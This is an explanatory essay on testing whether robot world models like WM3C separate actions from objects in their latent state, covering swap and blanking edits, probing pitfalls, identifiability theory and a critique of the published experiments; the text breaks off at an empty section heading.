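# Testing whether a world model separates actions from objects by editing its latent components

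## World models, latent components and what it means to edit one

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what an agent will observe next from the agent's past observations and actions. A robot with a good world model can use it to predict the result of a movement before making it. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, requires a world model to keep an internal state that summarises more than the current image, changes over time in a way that predicts what comes later, and reflects the consequences of the agent's actions. Researchers call this internal state the latent state, and in practice it is a vector, a long list of numbers.

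Most designers let training determine how information spreads over that list. Some reserve one block of numbers, called a component, for the action that a verb names ("push") and another for the object acted on ("puck"). Training may not fill the blocks that way. One way to check is to change a block by hand, turn the edited list into an image, and look at what changed. A simple example is a filmed scene in which a robot arm pushes a puck across a table.

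### One frame through the model

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, a standard example of a world model. An example input is the frame x_t in which the gripper has just touched the puck.

Before the frame x_t arrives, the transition model combines the previous latent state with the previous motor command into a running memory h_t. From h_t alone, it computes a probability distribution p(z_t | h_t) over the rest of the state, z_t. Once the frame arrives, the encoder uses x_t and h_t to compute a second distribution, q(z_t | h_t, x_t). A sample from q gives z_t, and the pair (h_t, z_t) is the latent state. The decoder turns that pair back into an image, ideally one with the gripper and the puck where they appear in x_t.

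Training adjusts all these networks together to lower a sum of penalties, and two of them matter here. The reconstruction loss is −ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t), the negative log-probability of the recorded frame under the decoder. For images this amounts to a squared difference between pixels: if the decoded picture has the puck too far to the left, the loss goes up. The other penalty ties the inferred state to the predicted one:

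KL( q(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t) )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. Hafner and colleagues use it in two loss terms. The first, with weight 1, pulls the prediction toward the state inferred from the frame, and the second, with weight 0.1, makes the inferred state more predictable. They switch off both terms when the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), because otherwise training could settle on states that are easy to predict because they contain almost no information about the image.

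Because of this tie, the model can run without new camera images. In such a run, called a rollout, the model feeds its predicted states back in, and the decoder turns them into images. Given five frames and a full list of motor commands, DreamerV3 predicted the next 45 frames of a maze and of a four-legged robot.

Some world models have no decoder. Kim's survey lists MuZero and V-JEPA 2 among the designs that predict something more abstract than pixels, so editing their latent components produces no image to inspect. DreamerV3 does reconstruct its inputs, and Hafner and colleagues tested how much this matters by stopping either the reconstruction signal or the reward signals from shaping the latent state. Across 14 tasks, performance depended mainly on the reconstruction signal.

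Neither penalty is defined in terms of verbs or objects. If two arrangements of the latent state give the same pictures and predictions, the training loss does little to favour the one a human would find tidy.

### Why a designer would want separate components

Suppose the training data contain "push puck" and "pull mug", and the robot then has to push a mug. If the latent state stores each task as a single unit, the model has to learn pushing a mug as a new task. If one component holds the verb and another holds the object, the model already has both parts and only needs to combine them. Ten verbs and ten objects make a hundred tasks, but this model would only have to learn the twenty verbs and objects.

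Wang and Huang (2025) built the robot model WM3C on this argument, in *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-Guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning*. They acknowledge that even a model with perfectly separated components would still have to learn something about how those components combine, because "open" means one movement for a door and another for a window.

The designer wants the model to be modular, meaning that separate components, or parts of the model, represent separate factors and each can change without the others. A factor is something that varies in the world, such as which object is on the table. A verb such as "push" is different from a motor command, which is a handful of numbers that moves the arm for a fraction of a second. The verb describes what a sequence of commands accomplishes, and the same command can occur in both a push and a pull.

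### Blanking edits and swap edits

Write the latent state as s = (c_verb, c_object) and the decoder as D. The unedited picture is D(c_verb, c_object). An edit, or latent intervention, keeps c_object, sets c_verb to some new value v, and decodes:

edited picture = D(v, c_object)

The edited picture should be compared with the picture decoded without the edit, not with the camera frame, because the decoder's own errors would otherwise be mistaken for effects of the edit.

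If the components are modular, changing c_verb changes what the arm is doing without affecting the puck. An edit's selectivity is the degree to which it changes only the intended factor. *DSReg* (2026), a paper on recovering the individual factors of simulated worlds, counts an edit as successful if the target factor reaches its goal while the other factors stay close to their starting values. The second condition matters as much as the first because an edit that scrambles the whole image also changes the arm.

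Everything then depends on v, and the choices fall into two families.

A *blanking edit* replaces the component with zeros, random noise, or an average over many frames. In the scene, the experimenter zeroes c_verb and looks for what goes missing. This is easy to do but hard to interpret, because a network has no built-in value that means "no verb". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about language models, where there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Averaging deletes the information that varies from input to input and preserves what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If every training frame contains an arm, an averaged c_verb may still carry the information that there is an arm, while a zeroed one may not. The two edits can therefore produce different pictures from the same model without either picture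 being wrong.

The choice of replacement value can greatly change the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports an example from language models. The experiment kept only a small set of parts that supposedly produced a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33 percent of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3 percent when they were values from other inputs. Most of what the network computes at a given position pushes against the eventual prediction, and zeroing removes that opposition, so the gap had little to do with the parts under study. Nobody has shown that image decoders behave this way, but it is still useful to know which replacement was used in any blanking result.

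A *swap edit* replaces the component with the value it takes in another real example. The experimenter runs the encoder on a second frame, in which the arm pulls a mug, takes c_verb from there, and puts it next to the c_object of the puck frame:

edited picture = D(c_verb from "pull mug", c_object from "push puck")

Interpretability researchers call this an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it in terms of a base input, which supplies everything that stays the same, and a source input, which supplies the part that changes. Swaps are useful because each one has a definite expected answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside language models, gives an example from arithmetic. The base is 17 + 25, where the units add up to 12 and a one carries over. The source is 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If part of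 the network holds the carried digit, then moving that part from source to base should make the network answer 32 instead of 42. It should not produce garbage or 77, the answer to the source problem.

In the puck scene, likewise, the picture should show the puck still in its place, with the arm posed for a pull. If a mug appears, c_verb also contained information about the object. If the picture does not change, the decoder was getting the arm's posture from somewhere else. Blanking separates these cases less cleanly because nobody can say beforehand what a picture of a puck with no verb should look like.

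Swaps are also preferable to zeroing because they are less likely to give an off-distribution state, a latent state unlike any that real inputs produce. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, describes replacing values with ones from other inputs as probably the most principled option, because each such value occurs naturally in the network. Some risk remains, since a natural verb value and a natural object value can still make an unnatural pair.

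### Reading a factor out of the state

Probing is an older way to look for a verb than editing, and it takes less work. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how researchers freeze the trained model, run it on labelled examples, collect the internal vectors, and train a small separate classifier to predict the labels from those vectors. Here the labels would be "push" and "pull". If the classifier does well on new frames, the latent state contains information about the verb.

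But the probe is a separately trained network, and it can use information that the world model never uses. It can also rely on something that is only correlated with what it is meant to detect. If most pushes in the data involve pucks and most pulls involve mugs, a probe can score well on verbs by recognising mugs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a linguistic example of this problem, in which a probe for parts of speech succeeds by using word frequency.

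Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this worry directly in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in one such network with about 83 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy was almost the same for a network trained on an equally large set that mixed the tenses. Much of the information came from ready-made word vectors. In networks of the same type that started from random vectors, accuracy fell to about 61 percent, still above chance.

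So a model does not necessarily use the information a probe finds in it, though sometimes it does. Belinkov's review describes one experiment in which slightly adjusting a language model's internal vectors with the help of a probe improved its grammar on purpose-built test sentences. In another experiment it describes, Elazar and colleagues found that erasing a property that probes could read easily did not necessarily do much harm to the model's predictions.

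World models show a similar gap. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared four variants of one model on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a block into position. Probes for the state of the scene and for the actions scored almost the same on all four variants, within 0.03 on the R² scale, where 1 is a perfect fit. Yet when a planner used the models to choose actions, its success rate ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 percent. The planner relied on distances between latent states, which can be useless for choosing an action even when the states contain every relevant fact. The experiment tested what a planner can do with a latent state, which is slightly different from what the model itself does with it, but it is still a strong warning against relying on a good probe score alone.

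An edit changes a latent component and lets the rest of the model run, so any change in the output happens because the model depends on that component.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a world model "has a verb component" may mean any of these:

- The latent state contains the verb.
- c_verb alone contains the verb.
- The model uses c_verb as the verb.

**The latent state contains the verb** if a simple function can recover the verb from it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) explain in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that the function has to be simple because a result obtained with an arbitrarily complicated one may reflect the function more than the network. They also count a representation as learned only if no equally simple function could have recovered the same thing from the raw input. This second condition matters especially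 in robotics, where some world models receive the instruction "push puck" along with the camera frame. A probe that finds "push" in such a model's latent state may only have recovered the instruction.

Testing whether c_verb alone contains the verb takes at least two probes. The verb should be readable from c_verb and unreadable from c_object. The second condition is harder to establish, because a probe can fail simply by being too weak for a tangled code. A clean edit does not settle the matter either. If c_object holds a spare copy of the verb that does not affect the decoded image, swapping c_verb will still change the image as hoped, without revealing the copy.

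The claim that the model uses c_verb as the verb is stronger than the claim that c_verb affects the picture. If zeroing c_verb makes the arm vanish, the decoder needs that block to draw an arm, but this doesn't show that the block determines which action the arm performs. For c_verb to work as the verb, inserting the value for "pull" must produce pulling, with both pucks and mugs, whichever frame the value came from. Showing that c_verb encodes the verb isn't enough either. A training term that rewards c_verb for matching the instruction can make the block encode the verb even if the decoder draws the arm from other numbers.

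The extent to which a network uses a component is also a matter of degree. Mueller and colleagues measure it as the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. The language model Llama-3.1 8B got 96 percent of two-digit addition problems right. But swapping the best candidate they found for the carried digit produced the predicted answer only 65 percent of the time, even though they tested only problems that the model got right. A network can be nearly perfect at a task and still have no part that behaves quite like the variable in the textbook method, or at least none that current search methods can find.

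Two parts of a world model could use c_verb. The decoder draws the present frame from it, and the transition model computes the next state from it. Decoding the edited frame tests only the decoder. In *Compact but Moving*, a study of edits in a small simulated world of two objects, Chen and Liu (2026) point out that an immediate change in a model's output does not show that its dynamics will keep the change going. For example, an arm that looks ready to pull in the edited frame might be pushing again a few predicted frames later.

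## Decoded images after an edit: the WM3C robot experiment

The robot model WM3C has one component for the verb in its instruction and another for the object. Wang and Huang edited each component and decoded the result into an image. Changing the verb component made the robot's gripper disappear from the picture but left the object as it was, while changing the object component altered the object's appearance but left the arm as it was. They concluded that the components match the meanings of the words. The pictures are evidence of some kind of separation, but a model that stores no verb could produce the same ones.

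### The training tasks

Wang and Huang trained WM3C on 18 of the 50 simulated robot-arm tasks in Meta-World. Each task comes with a short description in words, and they labelled each training task with a verb and an object. Some labels restate the task's name, such as "close, door". Others required some interpretation. Turning a dial became "open, dial", and a task called push-back became "pull, puck". Of the 14 objects, only the puck and the door appear with more than one verb.

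Training ran for 5 million simulator steps, about 280,000 per task. The model received the scene as 64-by-64-pixel images, in which a gripper is a small patch.

### How the words shape the latent state

WM3C is a modified DreamerV3. It still predicts the next latent state and corrects the prediction when a frame arrives, but the latent state now has two components, and each has its own transition model. In the task "push puck", the two predictions are

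c_verb ~ p( c_verb | "push", s_prev, a_prev )

c_object ~ p( c_object | "puck", s_prev, a_prev )

Here s_prev is the whole previous latent state, a_prev is the previous motor command, and "~" means the model samples from the distribution on the right. Each transition model receives only one of the two words, but both must receive the whole previous state, because the puck's next position depends on where the arm was.

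When a frame arrives, a second pair of networks infers the components from it. Each network also receives its own word, along with the entire encoded image. The KL penalty that ties predicted states to inferred ones becomes a sum of two penalties, one per component. Each component has 512 numbers of running memory and 16 discrete variables with 32 possible values each, so either one could hold a whole scene.

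The verb and object components both draw on the full image, so nothing described so far keeps information about the puck out of the verb component or information about the arm out of the object component. Wang and Huang added two things to the training to separate this information.

One addition is a set of mutual-information terms. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. For the verb, training pushes up the quantity

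I( verb ; c_verb | past ) − I( verb ; c_object | object, past )

where "verb" and "object" stand for the two words, and "past" for the previous latent state and motor command. The first part rewards the verb component for containing information about the verb. The second part penalises the object component for containing information about the verb that the object word does not already give away. A matching pair of terms does the same for the object word. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so extra networks estimate them during training. The terms come in gradually, because the early estimates are poor enough to destabilise the model.

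The verb component receives "push" as an input, so it can earn the reward by copying it. The penalty is also zero for the mug, whatever the object component contains, because the only training task with a mug is a "pull" task, so the word "mug" already determines the verb. Judging by the labels, the same is true of every object except the puck and the door.

The other addition is sparsity. Learned gates, which the paper calls masks, control which numbers reach the decoder, and a penalty pushes about a quarter of the gates shut. The reward predictor has its own gates, and the policy, the network that picks motor commands, receives only the numbers that pass through them. The gates act on single numbers, only in the running-memory part of each component, and do not sort those numbers into verb and object.

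The decoder has one more input that matters for the edits. This is a task embedding, a list of 128 numbers that the model learns for each task. With m for the gates and k for the task embedding, the decoded picture is

picture = D( m · (c_verb, c_object), k )

### What the edits did

The main paper shows edited images for four tasks (pulling a mug, closing a window, opening a drawer and unlocking a door), and the appendix has more. After the verb edit, the end of the arm and the joint next to it are gone, and the object is intact. Wang and Huang describe this "as expected for the executor of different verbs", meaning that the gripper is the part of the robot that carries out the verb. After the object edit, the arm is intact and the object looks significantly different. They conclude that WM3C learned modular components aligned with the meanings of the words, but grant that practical tasks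 may not meet all the conditions of their theorem about when a model can recover such components.

Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the values that were put into the edited components. A robot needs its gripper to push, pull and open, so a value taken from a real example of another verb should leave some sort of gripper in the picture. The gripper vanished, which makes zeros or noise more likely. If so, this was a blanking edit, which is harder to interpret than a swap.

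The experiment has no numerical score either. A simple one would compare how much the pixels change inside and outside the gripper's region, averaged over a few hundred frames. Without a score, readers have only the examples that Wang and Huang chose to print, and it is hard to know how typical those are. Their description of the object edit would also fit both a mug that turns into a puck and a mug that turns into a smear, since both look significantly different, but only the puck would suggest that the component works as a slot for objects.

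The paper and its appendix report no control edits. One control could overwrite equally many numbers picked at random from the whole latent state. Another could overwrite a wrongly drawn component, with half verb numbers and half object numbers. If the gripper vanished in those cases too, its disappearance would have little to do with the verb component.

This worry is realistic because world models easily lose small moving things. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, ran long rollouts of five unedited world models. The ball disappeared from DreamerV3's pictures, and a paddle disappeared from another model's. They suspected that ordinary training gives too little weight to small but important regions. When they trained DreamerV3 with an extra penalty for errors around the ball, the ball stayed visible and bounced off the paddle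 correctly.

If the gripper in WM3C is as fragile as that ball, many kinds of damage could erase it. The object edit left the arm in place, which is evidence against this, but only if the two edits disturbed the latent state by about the same amount. Without the values, we can't tell whether they did.

The most useful missing comparison is with a model that lacks the constraints. DreamerV3 has no verb component, so the experimenter would have to edit an arbitrary block of numbers. But Wang and Huang had already trained a version of WM3C that keeps the two components without the mutual-information terms and the gates, to see how much these help with the tasks. If the gripper also vanished from that version's decoded images after a verb edit, the constraints did not produce the separation, and giving each transition model its own word may be enough. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports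 the edit on either model.

### A component that only draws the gripper

The paper's results could come from a model that does not represent the verb. If the verb component held only the gripper's appearance and position, overwriting it would still erase the gripper and leave the object, and overwriting the object component would change the object and leave the gripper.

A model can draw the gripper correctly in every frame without any information about the verb. Meta-World's simulator moves the arm in response to motor commands, and the verb affects only which commands the policy chooses over many steps. Changing the verb should therefore make the gripper move differently, not make it disappear.

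A single decoded image cannot show how a gripper moves. WM3C's training tasks include both pushing and pulling a puck, which can look almost identical at the moment of contact. Locking and unlocking a door have the same problem. The arm's pose might hint at a pull, but a component that encoded only the gripper would also produce that pose. The experimenter would need several frames to tell two verbs apart, and would also have to change the word along with the component, because WM3C's transition model receives the word at every step and could restore the old verb.

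Swap edits would do more to tell the two explanations apart. The table gives the expected results for a frame from a push.

| Edit to c_verb | If c_verb holds only the verb | If c_verb holds only the gripper's appearance and position |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros or noise | No clear prediction | The gripper disappears |
| Value from another push, with the gripper elsewhere | The gripper stays where it is | The gripper jumps to the new place |
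| Value from a pull, with the gripper in the same place | Little change in the picture, but different movement afterwards | No change, in the picture or afterwards |

If a component held both the gripper's position and the verb, the gripper would jump to its position in the source frame and then move in the manner of the source verb. WM3C's component may well hold both, and that would be a respectable result, but the printed edits can't distinguish it from a component that doesn't hold the verb.

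### The task embedding

The edits also leave one of the decoder's inputs alone. After a verb edit with some new value v, the picture is

edited picture = D( m · (v, c_object), k )

The verb edit leaves the task embedding k unchanged. Each task has its own embedding, so k can identify the task as window closing, which fixes the verb, the object and most of the scenery. When the window still appears after the edit, that may be because c_object is intact or because the decoder draws the window from k, and either would look like selectivity. The decoder also has less need for a verb in c_verb, because k already determines which of the 18 tasks the robot is doing.

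But k stays constant throughout a task, so it carries no information about where the gripper is at a given moment. The decoder has to get that from the latent state. The object edit also changed the object's appearance while k stayed the same, so at least part of that appearance comes from the latent state.

Plausibly, k supplies what stays constant in a task and the components supply what varies. In that case, the gripper would be especially easy to remove by editing a component, because it moves more than anything else in the scene, and the furniture would be especially hard to remove. An experimenter could check this by keeping both components and swapping in the k of another task. If the decoded images changed from "close window" to "open drawer", including the furniture, then the components contribute less to the images than the edited pictures suggest. The paper and its appendix report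 no such edit.

### The case for a verb component

The best reply to these objections is that the gripper carries out the verb, so if the verb is visible anywhere in a still picture, it is visible there. A verb component that affects the gripper is therefore roughly what a designer would want, though it would be a failure if it changed the colour of the table.

The model learned from words, images, motor commands and rewards, without labels matching pixels to words, and the gripper ended up in the verb component. The mutual-information terms may explain this. The gripper's motion reveals the verb, so encoding the gripper in the object component incurs a penalty, at least in the tasks with a puck or a door. If that is what happened, the verb did influence how the model arranged its latent state, even if the verb component mostly encodes the gripper.

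The verb edit mainly affected the arm and the object edit mainly affected the object, a pattern that is unlikely to happen by accident. If WM3C had spread the arm and the object evenly over both components, either edit should have damaged both. If the edits had corrupted the decoder's input as a whole, the entire image should have degraded. A gripper that is easily distorted in decoding could explain the result of the verb edit, but not why the arm survived the object edit.

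This makes it likely that the decoder draws the gripper mostly from one component and the object's appearance mostly from the other. It is weaker evidence that the components match the words. With the gripper in one component and the object in the other, only two arrangements are possible, so the expected one would occur half the time by chance. Finding the same arrangement in several separately trained models would be more convincing. Wang and Huang trained three models to measure success rates, but the paper and its appendix do not report whether the edits had the same effect in each.

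The reply also does not address how the verbs differ. All ten verbs in the training tasks involve the same gripper, and none of the edits tested whether the verb component determines what the gripper does.

### Success on new tasks

Wang and Huang tested WM3C on nine Meta-World tasks from outside the training set to see how well it handles new combinations of familiar words. Seven of the tasks recombine words from training. For example, the model was trained on "pull, mug" and "push, puck", and then had to push the mug. The other two tasks each contain a new word, "press-side" or "coffee button".

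Each trained model then practised each new task for 250,000 steps. In WM3C, this training could change only the task embedding, the gates, the policy, and the networks that infer and predict the components. The image encoder and decoder stayed fixed. Training could change every part of the two comparison models, DreamerV3 and MT-SAC. MT-SAC learns which commands to give without using a world model.

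On the seven recombined tasks, WM3C had higher success rates than DreamerV3. The better of its two versions used a masked autoencoder, an image network that learns by filling in hidden patches of a picture. On the two tasks with a new word, the result was probably mixed. Wang and Huang write that WM3C "performs better in one case and worse in both cases", which is contradictory, but they conclude that adjusting these parts may not always be enough for new words.

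Separated components could produce this pattern, but so could several other things. The 250,000 adaptation steps are nearly as many as the average training task received, so the final success rate depends heavily on what the model learned during adaptation. The success rate before any practice would measure recombination better. However, Wang and Huang note that most tasks needed far fewer than the 250,000 steps allowed.

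WM3C also had more information about its task than DreamerV3. It received the two words and the task embedding, and the paper describes no such input for DreamerV3. Closing, locking and unlocking a door all begin with an image of a door, so a model that has to infer the task from the image is at a disadvantage. Wang and Huang report that DreamerV3 struggled on some training tasks, including unlocking the door.

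In a stricter test, *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained world models on one task and evaluated them, without further training, on others that combine familiar positions and movements in unfamiliar ways. A model trained on recordings of an agent pushing a block did badly when the new goal was to steer around the block. In the recordings, an agent far from the block usually moves toward it, so a model can fit the data by predicting movement toward the block and largely ignoring the command. The predictions were less sensitive to the command in regions where the recorded behaviour was one-sided.

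Nam and colleagues did not test WM3C, so its components might do better. Their results also show that more accurate prediction does not guarantee better planning. In a navigation task with two rooms, the models predicted the new routes more accurately than the old ones, but those that worked from images became worse at planning.

### Success without the constraints

Wang and Huang also ran ablations. They removed the mutual-information terms and the gates together, retrained WM3C on five tasks and on all 18, and measured success rates. The full model learned faster both times, and its advantage was larger with 18 tasks, which fits the idea that separating components helps more when there are more of them to recombine.

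The run with five tasks fits that idea less well. The tasks were to push a puck, open a faucet, pull a handle, lock a door and open a drawer. Each object appears only once, so the object alone determines the task, and the ability to recombine verbs with objects gains the model nothing in training, yet the constraints still helped. They probably help in some way other than separating verbs from objects, and the gates are an obvious candidate because they shrink the policy's input.

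None of the ablations removed the division into two components. The stripped-down model still had the task embedding and separate transition models, each with its own word. To measure what the division contributes, one would train a model that receives the same words and embedding but keeps everything in a single latent state. If that model succeeded as often as WM3C, the advantage over DreamerV3 would come from the task information.

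Other ways of dividing a model also work on Meta-World. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes specialised parts that depend on the task, alongside a shared core, and reports an average success rate of 74.5 percent within 300,000 steps. The set-ups differ, so this number is not comparable with WM3C's, but a high success rate is compatible with very different internal arrangements.

An agent can succeed even with a poor world model. Lu and colleagues reproduced five agents that learn using world models, froze each world model, and trained a new policy entirely inside it. They then tested the new policies in the real game of Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. The original DreamerV3 agent scored −5.5 and the new policy scored −20.9. For another agent, STORM, the scores were 18.7 and −21. Each result comes from a single training run, but the policy trained inside the frozen DreamerV3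 model did worse than the original agent in 23 of 26 Atari games.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the world model in such an agent may only need to be accurate about situations close to what the agent is currently doing, because it keeps retraining on new experience. WM3C's training also alternates between improving the policy and improving the world model, so its policy could succeed even if its world model isn't reliable in general. Lu and colleagues tested their suggestion by freezing world models partway through training. DreamerV3 then performed worse but another agent, Simulus, did not, so constant retraining is at most part of the explanation.

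## What theory guarantees, and why good reconstruction proves little

WM3C's decoder can draw its scenes accurately, but this doesn't show that the model has found the right components. For every model that keeps verb and object in separate components, there is another that draws exactly the same pictures from components that mix them. Distinguishing the two models therefore requires information beyond the pictures. Wang and Huang use the words of the instruction and prove a theorem about when those words are enough, but their robot tasks fall well short of the theorem's requirements.

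### The same pictures from a different code

Let E be the encoder, D the decoder and T the transition model, with s for the latent state and a for the motor command. Choose any invertible function R on latent states, meaning a recoding that loses nothing, and use it to build a second model:

E′(x) = R( E(x) )

D′(s′) = D( R⁻¹(s′) )

T′(s′, a) = R( T( R⁻¹(s′), a ) )

The new encoder recodes its output, and the new decoder undoes the recoding before it draws anything:

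D′( E′(x) ) = D( R⁻¹( R( E(x) ) ) ) = D( E(x) )

Every reconstruction is identical, so the reconstruction loss is too. Rollouts also match, because the new transition model undoes the recoding, predicts what the old one would have predicted, and recodes the result. The KL penalty can't distinguish the two models either, because applying the same invertible recoding to two distributions doesn't change the divergence between them.

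Real networks can't represent every possible R. DreamerV3, for example, builds part of its state from discrete variables, and most recodings would break that form. Such restrictions may favour some codes over others, but they have no particular connection to verbs.

A model with only two numbers shows what goes wrong. Let v be 1 for "push" and −1 for "pull", and let o be 1 for the puck and −1 for the mug. R rotates the pair by 45 degrees:

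u₁ = (v − o) / √2

u₂ = (v + o) / √2

| Scene | Tidy code (v, o) | Rotated code (u₁, u₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Push puck | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Pull mug | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Push mug | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Pull puck | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |

The rotated decoder computes v = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and o = (u₂ − u₁)/√2 and then draws the scene as before, so it is impossible to tell from unedited pictures which code the model uses.

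Edits do reveal it. Adding 1 to v changes only the verb, but adding 1 to u₁ changes both factors, raising v by 0.71 and lowering o by 0.71.

Swap edits on the rotated model can be more confusing. Suppose the experimenter starts from "push puck" and takes one number from a source scene, "pull mug". In the tidy model, swapping v correctly gives "pull puck". In the rotated model, swapping u₁ does nothing because it is 0 in both scenes, while swapping u₂ turns the whole scene into "pull mug". An experimenter who tried only this source scene could easily conclude that u₁ is unused and u₂ stores whole tasks. But taking u₁ from "pull puck" instead gives v = 0, which is neither verb, and o = 2, which is twice as large as any object value in the table.

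### The origin of the limit, and what escapes it

Statisticians studied this problem long before world models existed. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the linear case, in which each measurement is a weighted sum of hidden factors. If the factors are Gaussian (distributed as bell curves), no amount of data can distinguish them from a rotated version. Requiring the factors to be independent doesn't help, because if v and o are independent Gaussians of equal width, so are u₁ and u₂. In linear models, factors that are not Gaussian can be recovered.

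Image decoders are far from linear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; journal version 1999) that if the function mixing the factors can take any form, there are always infinitely many solutions. For example, given the brightness of two pixels, we can replace the second pixel's brightness with its percentile among all frames in which the first pixel is equally bright. That percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever the first pixel's brightness, so the two numbers are independent, and together they still determine both pixels. Any single pixel would therefore count as a true factor if independence were the test.

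Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, applied the same reasoning to networks meant to separate factors without labels. They proved that any set of two or more independent, continuous factors has infinitely many recodings in which every new number depends on every old one, yet the overall distribution of values, and therefore of pictures, stays the same. Pictures alone can't determine which code generated them, so the code a method learns from them must be mixed up relative to at least one of the possible codes. Unlike the recoding by R, their proof requires independent factors, though they expect something similar for dependent ones.

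Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets, with six settings and 50 random starting points for each. The settings and the random starting point seemed to matter more than the method. They found no reliable way to identify the well-separated models without labels.

Separation may still be possible in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for the structure of real data, and that a model may naturally learn the right code. But that result would depend on the structure of the data and the model's built-in biases, and low reconstruction loss is no evidence that they have produced separation.

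Designers can add information by labeling some of the factors, using the order of frames in a video, or restricting how the decoder combines its components. *Intervening to learn and compose causally disentangled representations* (Markham, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on several contexts, with an added module whose structure can change between them, much as an experimenter intervenes on one cause at a time. WM3C adds information mainly through words.

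### What WM3C's theorem assumes

Wang and Huang aim for block-wise identifiability, which means that c_verb = h(ĉ_verb), where c_verb is the true component, ĉ_verb is the learned one, and h is some invertible function. The learned block then contains exactly the same information as the true block, but each of its coordinates may depend on all of the true block's coordinates.

The theorem assumes that each true component follows a distribution that depends on its own word, the whole previous state and the previous motor command, and that the current state then produces the image and the reward. The proof also assumes that the learned model matches the distribution of the data exactly, which finite training can only approximate. It makes five further assumptions.

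1. The image and the reward together determine the whole state, and they do so smoothly. A still frame doesn't show how fast a puck is sliding, and a gripper can hide part of what it holds. This assumption also limits what a verb component can be. If "push" and "pull" differ in some way that leaves no trace in the current image or reward, that difference can't be part of the state.

2. States with zero probability take up no volume in the state space. Solid bodies can't overlap, so a robot scene has many impossible arrangements, unless the state space is defined to leave them out.

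3. The probability density of each number in the state is smooth enough to differentiate. WM3C's own components don't have such a density. Part of each component is discrete, and the rest is a running memory that the past fully determines.

4. Once the words, the previous state and the previous command are known, the numbers in the current state are independent of one another. Contact makes this doubtful. If a grip slips unpredictably, the gripper and the puck shift together.

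5. If a component contains n numbers, its word takes at least n + 1 different values, and these values affect the component in sufficiently different ways.

The fifth assumption does most of the work, and the proof shows where the n + 1 comes from.

### From differences between words to a zero block

The proof has to rule out codes like the rotated one, in which the true verb depends on a number in the learned object component. Let sᵢ be a number in the true verb component and ŝⱼ a number in the learned object component. The proof must show that ∂sᵢ/∂ŝⱼ = 0 for every such pair.

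The true state and the learned state account for the same images, so some invertible function h turns the learned state into the true one. Their log densities agree apart from a correction for how h stretches space:

log p(s | words, past) = log p̂(ŝ | words, past) + log |det J⁻¹|

J is the Jacobian of h, the matrix of derivatives of each true number with respect to each learned number. By the fourth assumption, each log density is a sum with one term per number, and qᵢ is the term for sᵢ.

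Differentiating this equation with respect to ŝⱼ gives an equation that contains the derivatives ∂sᵢ/∂ŝⱼ, but also the stretching term, which nobody knows. Wang and Huang get rid of it by comparing two tasks. Write the equation once for "push puck" and once for "pull puck", and subtract. The stretching term doesn't depend on the words, so it cancels. Everything that depends on the object's word cancels as well, because the word is "puck" both times. This leaves

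Σᵢ [ qᵢ′(sᵢ ; pull) − qᵢ′(sᵢ ; push) ] · ∂sᵢ/∂ŝⱼ = 0

where the sum runs over the n numbers in the true verb component, and the prime marks a derivative with respect to sᵢ.

This is one equation with n unknowns. Comparing "push" with another verb gives a second equation with the same unknowns. Solving for all n unknowns takes n such equations, and therefore n verbs besides "push". If the bracketed differences form an invertible matrix, as the fifth assumption requires, the only solution is that all the derivatives are zero.

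In the two-number example, n is 1, so two verbs are enough. Suppose that v follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 for "push" and on −1 for "pull". Then q′ is −(v − 1) for "push" and −(v + 1) for "pull", and subtracting the first from the second gives −2. The equation becomes −2 · ∂v/∂u₂ = 0. But ∂v/∂u₂ is 0.71 in the rotated model, so the equation rules that model out. The rotated model fails because u₂ changes whenever the verb changes, when it should depend only on the object's word.

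The Jacobian now has a zero block:

| | Learned verb component | Learned object component |
|---|---|---|
| **True verb component** | Invertible | 0 |
| **True object component** | Not yet restricted | Invertible |

The true verb component therefore depends only on the learned verb component. The zero block alone does not rule out verb information in the learned object component. Ruling that out requires repeating the argument with the roles exchanged, using tasks in which the object changes and the verb stays the same. If the object component has m numbers, this takes m + 1 objects.

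The guarantee holds only up to recoding within each block, so it covers some edits but not others. Swapping in a whole verb block from another frame inserts that frame's true verb component, however the block encodes it. Filling the block with zeros inserts h(0), which could correspond to any verb or to an arm in an odd position, so the theorem would not predict the result even if all five assumptions held. Averaging two codes for "push" also need not give a code for "push".

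### Seventeen pairs out of 140

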